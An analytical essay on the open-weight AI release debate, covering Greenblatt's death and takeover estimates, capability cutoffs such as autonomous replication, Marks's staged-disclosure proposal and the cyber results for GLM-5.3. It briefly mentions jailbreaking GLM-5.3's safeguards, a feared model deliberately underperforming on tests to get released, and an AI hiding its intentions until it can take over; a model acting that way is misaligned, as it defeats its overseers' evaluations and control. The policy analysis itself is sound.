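In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would "actually slow things down", and acknowledges that it would require a real sacrifice from Anthropic. But the law wouldn't apply to models used only internally, so a company could keep its best models for its own research, where outsiders would see even less of them than they do now. Any model it did sell would be available to everyone without reliable safeguards, so the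 law might not make anyone safer even if it slowed development.

The revenue argument also depends on who pays for open models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, an essay from July 2026, says that if open developers train on the outputs of closed models, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, a fall in the closed companies' income would eventually slow both groups. Chinese developers may also receive state subsidies, which can keep a developer going after its investors would have given up. The writer thinks outsiders probably can't fully estimate the size of these subsidies.

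Every step in this chain is plausible, but its supporters have mostly asserted it. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 might never have paid for Claude, and investors who see free models catching up could put in more money to stay ahead.

### Who has the computing power

The most alarming kind of acceleration is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on LessWrong on 24 November 2026, danielms argued that open models won't start this process because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work on their own for long enough. In danielms's view, companies behind the frontier also couldn't use them for it, because AI research and training need enormous amounts of computing power. The leading companies have that power, but their internal models are far ahead of the open ones,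 by a margin that danielms thinks is probably growing. At the start of the post, danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

Scott Alexander has changed his mind for a similar reason. In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He and others assumed at the time that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so anyone with an open model could have been "their own frontier lab". He finds the present situation less frightening because people can use an open model but "not improve upon it".

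That claim is too strong if taken literally, because people regularly improve open models by retraining them, often for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that governments might be able to prevent a $30 billion training run, but would find it much harder to prevent a $4,500 one. Another imagined that anyone could leave agents built on a future Llama running indefinitely to look for ways to improve Llama. That commenter was somewhat reassured that most people couldn't afford to train the next generation from scratch, the barrier that danielms and Alexander rely on.

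The height of that barrier is uncertain. Locus's results give danielms some support, since Locus needed a great deal of computing power to beat the human baseline, even though improving existing models takes comparatively little. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement by two of its researchers and seven other economists. The paper uses simple economic models of how AI might speed up AI research. Such models can show which assumptions matter, but they don't measure how far someone could get with an open model and a modest number of chips.

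The compute argument also leaves out published research. A student who finds a better training method on a small open model can publish it, and a company with a data centre can then use it to speed up the frontier. So danielms gives a good reason to think that users of today's open models won't start a runaway process by themselves, but that doesn't rule out the slower kind of help to capabilities that worried people in D0TheMath's thread.

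danielms wants governments to stop frontier AI development and says that this doesn't require banning open-weight models. That is true on the day the pause begins. But if the leading companies stopped, the developers of open models would catch up with them, within months if the gap is as small as Alexander thinks. The pause would then have to stop those developers too, and everyone would already have the weights of models close to the frontier. Only the shortage of computing power would still keep their users from going further.

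## At what capability should releases stop?

Greenblatt's view that the research benefit outweighs a great many deaths comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a cost-benefit analysis he posted on both forums in June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with an ordinary science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Greenblatt thinks it probably wouldn't be bad on balance if anyone could download a model with that ability, although he expects such a release to kill people.

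### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Greenblatt estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over many possible years, and in most of them few or no people would die. He is comparing this with a world where only closed models have the ability and their developers guard them well.

Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest of the total must come from the added risk above 0.1% and from outcomes worse than Covid, such as a wave of bioterrorism in which news of one attack inspires others, as happens with mass shootings.

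A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* compared Greenblatt's estimate with past deaths from epidemics. Epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be 2.36 million people in 2025, so Greenblatt's figure adds about 4%. The commenter couldn't tell whether that was too low or too high. Greenblatt replied that more formal models based on expert surveys exist, but he thought they weren't public yet.

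One LessWrong reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists could already do enormous damage by simpler means but don't, which suggests that very few of them are trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but said a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this small. That answer is fair, but it also means we would learn almost nothing about whether the estimate is right from several years without an attack.

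Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a service, and he doubts it would. If bioweapons and ordinary economic benefits were all that mattered, he would consider the release harmful.

### Why he still thinks the release is worth it

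Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible futures, through takeover and other causes. He thinks open models lower this figure by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and by showing the public what AI can do. Public awareness might also make it harder for a small group to use AI to stage a coup.

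He doesn't work out how much the figure would have to fall, but we can roughly estimate the break-even point from his numbers. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. Preventing one in 16,000 of those deaths would save 100,000 people, enough to offset one year of deaths in his bioweapon estimate. Offsetting ten years of such deaths would require preventing one in 1,600.

This is a low bar, but if open models instead made those deaths one part in 16,000 more likely, they would kill another 100,000 people on top of the victims of bioterrorism. So the verdict depends mainly on whether open models raise or lower the risk of takeover, and there is too little evidence about their research benefits to tell. Greenblatt himself thinks that helping outsiders advance general capabilities is probably bad on balance. In the comments on Sam Marks's *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), two readers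 reported skimming summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2. They judged about seven more useful for safety, five more useful for capabilities and eight neutral. This slightly supports Greenblatt's argument for open models, but a count of papers can't show which of them changed the chance of a catastrophe.

Commenters also described two ways open models could increase the larger risk, either of which would be enough to reverse the verdict even if its effect were small. North Korea probably couldn't train a frontier model from scratch, but it might be able to retrain one that someone else had published. A surge in bioterrorism could also impair people's judgement just when decisions about AI matter most, as Covid seemed to make societies "dumber and more reactive".

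Greenblatt says he would reject the trade if he expected companies and governments to handle future risks reasonably, because there would then be less risk for open models to reduce. Oddly, this means that the less someone trusts institutions to manage AI, the more reason they have to accept a release those institutions can't reverse.

### Greenblatt's release lines

Greenblatt would probably stop open-weight releases once models can speed up algorithmic progress (getting more out of the same computing power) by about 1.5 times. He would also stop them once models are capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which means copying themselves, obtaining resources and continuing to run without human help. Beyond either point, a published model could itself contribute a good deal to a loss of control, the risk that releases were supposed to reduce. He is less certain about stopping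 releases once models can speed up research into new bioweapons, rather than only help amateurs with known ones. He might also accept very capable open models if alignment seemed basically solved.

ARA is hard to use as a cutoff because a model can have only some of the abilities it requires. A model might be able to install itself on a rented server but not earn the rent. Users can often add a missing ability after release, as Mowshowitz argued about reasoning models, so it would be safer to stop releases some way before full ARA. A commenter on Marks's post thought developers now had enough experience of such improvements to estimate a safety margin, though something unexpected could still exceed it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post feared that a dangerous model would deliberately do badly on the developer's tests, be released, and start copying itself, which no margin would prevent.

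Below these capability thresholds, Greenblatt advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against releases. He thinks the releases probably help their cause, and open weights are popular enough that the fight would be hard. He isn't persuaded that an early campaign would set a useful precedent, since it would be a big fight over a demand the campaigners only half believe in. He won't campaign for releases either, because they would be "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he would criticise companies for breaking their own safety policies, testing badly or misleading people about the danger. Above these thresholds, he expects most large companies and governments to lose interest in publishing weights, so he sees little need for a campaign.

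One commenter disagreed about staying quiet, arguing that people who call such releases a terrible idea in advance will have credibility after something goes wrong. Ngo had the opposite worry in 2023, that early warnings would look like false alarms. Each could be right about a different model, which is one more reason for campaigners to say exactly what level of capability they object to.

A reader from outside AI thought the whole discussion served the interests of the leading companies, and compared it with US attempts to restrict encryption. That suspicion is reasonable when a company argues that only its competitors' products are dangerous. It applies poorly to Greenblatt, who advises people not to fight most open releases.

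Greenblatt wants DNA synthesis companies to screen orders automatically and verify their customers' identities, whether or not developers release model weights. He thinks this could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but not from models that can help with advanced weapons research. He also wants developers to filter virology out of the training data. Because a terrorist could train the model on the missing material, Greenblatt guesses that filtering would cut the risk only to a half or a third. He considers it unacceptable to publish such a model without serious testing.

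### The verdict on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss two months later. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Greenblatt tentatively supported the release as good on balance, though he estimated that it would kill perhaps 2,000 people in expectation. He expected it to help research at Redwood, his own organisation, and at similar ones.

The figure is lower partly because he counted only deaths that wouldn't have happened without gpt-oss. He said the number would be higher if no one else published models, or if everyone else were at least as careful as OpenAI. This is the right way to judge one release, but it can miss how small contributions add up, a weakness Mowshowitz saw in OpenAI's own comparison. Greenblatt saw it too, and thought the total risk from models this capable mattered more for avoiding "a race to the bottom".

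OpenAI also said it had filtered the training data. Greenblatt guessed that the filtering had done very little, since the model still scored well on a virology test where a good filter should have lowered its score.

One commenter replied that OpenAI had trained the model to do well on benchmarks, and that it posed "next to zero risk" because it performed poorly elsewhere. Greenblatt found this plausible and said he had only looked at benchmark scores. Someone with laboratory experience added that written tests don't measure skills such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample. Both comments suggest that 2,000 may be too high, but neither includes a measurement to replace it.

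### Preparing society before publishing

Greenblatt's lines depend mostly on what a model can do. Marks, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a rule that also depends on how well the rest of the world can cope. Marks modelled it on what security researchers do when they find a flaw in widely used encryption. Criminals can exploit the flaw if it is published immediately, but nobody will repair it if it stays secret, so the researchers warn those affected, allow time for repairs and then publish. When Google broke SHA-1, a cryptographic function in wide use, it gave people 90 days to stop using it.

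Under Marks's protocol, evaluators would first find out what new harms the model makes possible, using retraining, extra software and help from the best closed model. They would disclose these harms, and the developer would work with others to make them manageable. If the model could write excellent phishing emails, for example, someone would have to provide a free tool that reliably detects them. Once an authority had certified that society could cope, the developer could release the model. Marks thought Llama 2 would have passed immediately, while a model that could teach anyone to make a black hole out of rocks and air would never pass.

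Because the developer couldn't set a deadline, others could delay their repairs forever, and Marks suggests fining those who do. One commenter expected an effective ban even on models far behind the frontier, because nobody could show that a model enables no new harms. Another feared instead that a developer would promise a biodefence programme within four years, then insist on publishing after four years even if the programme didn't exist.

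Marks endorsed his own proposal only about 50%, mainly because a few evaluators might miss what millions of users would discover. He also thought it might well turn into "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". The proposal's best feature is that the two sides don't have to agree about the future. If the feared harms are imaginary, testing will be short and the developer can publish.

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI published an earlier, simpler version of this idea in the policy paper whose citations 1a3orn checked. It said developers should assess a model's risks first and not publish the model if they are too high. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave Canadian parliamentarians a similar rule, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, which was to publish every model that doesn't carry risks such as help with an unprecedentedly powerful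 bioweapon. Most people in this debate could accept that rule and still disagree about nearly every model, because it doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

### How much time there is

Marks's protocol relies on closed models being well ahead of open ones, so that defenders can use the closed models to prepare. He imagined a two-year lead and noted that Llama 2 was slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which had come out 20 months earlier.

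The lead is now much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on an index of several tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap hasn't shrunk steadily, since the largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its own general index.

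The lag seems longer for cyberattacks. The July 2026 estimate of four to seven months that Mowshowitz cited comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The lower end is based on 70 separate tasks and the upper end on attacks on simulated company networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared a newer model, GLM-5.3, with leading closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so these results don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

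Once a closed model reaches a capability threshold for stopping open releases, developers of open models may be only three to seven months from reaching it too.

### Have open models crossed the lines?

Open models have probably reached the level at which Greenblatt expected 100,000 deaths a year. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is half a year newer than Claude Opus 4. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and that it refused none of the risky ones. This doesn't prove that an amateur could make a weapon with it. Anthropic had said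 only that it couldn't rule this out for Opus 4, and the question about laboratory skill remains open.

The evidence on ARA is more reassuring, though indirect. In one of AISI's simulated networks, an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, even though nobody was defending the network. A model that can't finish such an attack would probably struggle to keep itself running against people trying to shut it down.

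No benchmark score directly shows whether a model would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. danielms doubts that open models can do AI research by themselves, but Greenblatt's threshold only requires them to speed it up. The speed-up would also depend on the user's computing power, so the same model might meet the threshold in a large company's data centre but not elsewhere.

The clearest recent jump in capability was in hacking, for which Greenblatt sets no threshold. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reported Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's next model, which was available to download and had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical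 software.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a test in which models had to build a complete attack from a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but these techniques didn't work on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the underlying finding is hard to dismiss as marketing because CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model.

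Z.ai had anticipated some of this. It delayed the weights and let selected security partners use the model first, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay and early partner access resemble the first steps of Marks's protocol. But Z.ai published the weights within weeks, which was far too little time to make society robust to them.

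The case weakens Greenblatt's expectation that developers will stop by themselves, since Z.ai considered the danger serious enough to delay the release but then went ahead. The essay *Open Weight Durability* (2026) gives a different reason to expect releases to end. It argues that open models almost certainly don't pay for themselves, and that a Chinese company probably wouldn't release one that beat Claude or GPT. That may be right, but releases would then stop when a company takes the lead, which could be well after its models become dangerous.

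### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, Alexander argues that safety advocates shouldn't try to set a capability limit in advance. He thinks the public hates making sacrifices to prevent disasters but demands drastic action as soon as one has happened. He therefore wants advocates to save their political capital for dangers where a first warning would come too late. AI takeover is one of these, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

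Alexander expects that criminals would use AI hacking to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, and that governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. He thinks bioterrorism is scarier, but most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first doubling, he predicts, will look like an anthrax attack that kills two people instead of one, after which governments would panic. Until then, he would state his prediction honestly and let supporters of open weights try to prove him wrong.

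He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm people enough even without a biological attack. The hacking argument works only if governments respond to computer crime with rules that also cover biology. A ban would also come too late to stop the release of the model that caused the alarm, and an American ban wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

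People also have to recognise the warning. Someone who attacks with a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. Citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

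Later that month, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. A disclosure isn't an attack, and closed models find vulnerabilities too, so this may not be the disaster Alexander has in mind. Releases continued anyway. By Raschka's dates, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. A few weeks is too short to refute Alexander's prediction about governments, but it is a large part of a three-month lead.
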